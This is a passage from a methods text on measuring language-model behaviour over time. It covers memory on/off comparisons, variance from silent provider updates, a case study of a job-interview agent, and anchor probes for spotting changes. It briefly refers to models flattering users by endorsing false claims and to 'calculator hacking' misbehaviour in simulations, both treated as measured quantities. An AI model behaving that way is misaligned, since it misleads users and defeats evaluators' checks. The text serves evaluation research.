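A direct test would run the same probes on the same accounts with memory on and off, and treat the user as a level of the analysis. If everything else is equal, differences between users should disappear when memory is off. If they remain, personal information is entering the context some other way, such as through the user's location or saved instructions.

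The average alone can miss the effect. Suppose that with memory off, a model endorses a false claim 10 percent of the time for every user. With memory on, it does so 5 percent of the time for nine tenths of users and 55 percent of the time for the rest. The overall rate is still 10 percent:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

But between-user variance has risen from 0 to 0.0225, out of a total of 0.09, so the ICC for users has risen from 0 to 0.25. Two replies per user in each condition are enough to detect this in a large sample. When a user's first reply fails, the second also fails 10 percent of the time with memory off and 32.5 percent of the time with memory on.

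Testing an assistant's use of memory by matching words requires a comparison condition without memory, because some words match by coincidence. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* gave some simulated assistants facts about the user and searched the conversations for words from those facts. Depending on the model, the words appeared in 40 to 81 percent of conversations with the facts and in 11 to 28 percent of those without. The assistants in the second group never received the facts, so those matches must be coincidences.

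When conversations don't start blank, one measurement can also influence the next, because the product may store a probe or the answer to it. A developer can avoid this by copying each user's stored memory and running every probe on a fresh copy. Outside researchers usually can't, so they should randomize the order of the probes and conditions and delete each test conversation, along with anything saved from it. Because companies revise memory features, a published result should include the date and the exact memory settings.

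### Updates that look like variation

Suppose a model's sycophancy scores average 40, with a variance of 96 across conversations. Halfway through a study, the provider installs an update that raises the average to 50 and changes nothing else. A researcher who doesn't know about the update will pool the two halves and find a variance of 96 + 25, or 121. About a fifth of that variance comes from the difference between the two versions, but the researcher will attribute all of it to variation within one model. Scores from conversations close together in time will also correlate at about 0.2, as they might if the model had memory between them.

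A model's behavior can change because of new weights, an edit to the system prompt or a change in the software that serves the model. System prompt edits contributed to the week-to-week variation in ChatGPT's misbehavior, and the error over calculator hacking in OpenAI's simulations suggests that changes in serving software can also affect behavior. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends recording the provider, model version and date of every query, and lists silent provider updates among the common reasons why others can't repeat a study.

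### An interview agent in production

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how hard these changes are to identify in one deployed system, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one batch every two weeks. They used a checklist of nine areas, such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation, and separately flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

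On April 12, the firm installed a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a heavily revised prompt. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after this update with the two before it. The quality index, which averages the nine areas, rose by 0.20 standard deviations. A company that watched only this index would have recorded an improvement, although critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points.

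Four batches are too few to be sure of either change. The rise in the index had a *p*-value of 0.008 when Zhang and Esposito treated every recording as independent, but 0.29 when they allowed for similarities among recordings in the same batch. A fault in the recording system may also have contributed to the rise in critical failures by making good interviews look broken.

The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, when the firm's records show no update to the live agent. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, or the vendor may have altered its model. The applicants may also have been different, since the share of interviews for software jobs had grown from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in May. The data don't show which explanation is correct. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new evaluations, unexplained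 movement of this kind could be as large as the April change, though the plausible range is one to 21 weeks.

The reviewers changed as well. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw scores show almost no improvement in the agent, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusting for the difference between reviewers raises the trend to 0.102. This adjustment was possible only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. When an AI judge is updated, the old and new versions likewise need to score some of the same batches, since the new version is in effect a new reviewer.

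### Anchor probes

A researcher who can't see a provider's changes can still detect many of their effects with anchor probes, a fixed set of contexts rerun at regular intervals. Ding and colleagues similarly reused the same questions across models so that the results could be compared. In September 2026 they extended the study to newer models and found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

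Reusing the same contexts makes comparisons over time more precise, as it does for comparisons between models. In the sycophancy example, differences between contexts contribute 46 to the variance of one model's scores, and replay noise contributes 50. If a researcher runs 100 contexts a week with five replays each and draws new contexts every week, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 1.06 points. If the contexts stay the same, the differences between them cancel and the standard error falls to 0.45. An update that raised every score by 1.5 points would then equal 3.4 standard errors instead of 1.4.

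Borderline requests are the most sensitive anchors for detecting a change. Suppose an update raises the log-odds of refusing by 0.5. The refusal rate rises from 50 to 62 percent on a borderline request, but only from 99 to 99.4 percent on a request that the model almost always refused. With 200 replies before the update and 200 after, the first change is about 2.5 standard errors and the second is less than half of one. Researchers should choose the borderline requests with one set of replays and measure their starting rates with another, because some will have looked borderline only by chance. The anchors should also include a few requests that the model should never grant, since a single failure on one of them is worth investigating.

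To find the cause of a change, the researcher can run the anchors both through the product and through direct calls with a system prompt that never changes, and have the judge grade a set of old transcripts again. Any of the causes below could move the average in live traffic, but each leaves a different pattern:

| What changed | Anchors through the product | Anchors with a fixed system prompt | Old transcripts, graded again |
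|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Scores move | Scores move | Same |
| The product's system prompt | Scores move | Same | Same |
| The judge | Scores move | Scores move | Scores move |
| The users | Same | Same | Same |

A change in the serving software can be mistaken for a change in weights if both routes use that software. Repeating scripted interviews with the interview agent every two weeks would have shown whether the jump in May came from the applicants.

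Anchors need a high alarm threshold. At the usual 5 percent level, a weekly check gives two or three false alarms a year, so the researcher should repeat the run before announcing a change. Anchors also need to stay private so that developers can't train on them. A fixed set of anchors with a fixed rubric can detect only what it covers. While micro1 was testing unreleased versions of its agent, one reviewer's overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the scores in the nine areas barely moved. The reviewer had noticed a fault that the checklist didn't include.
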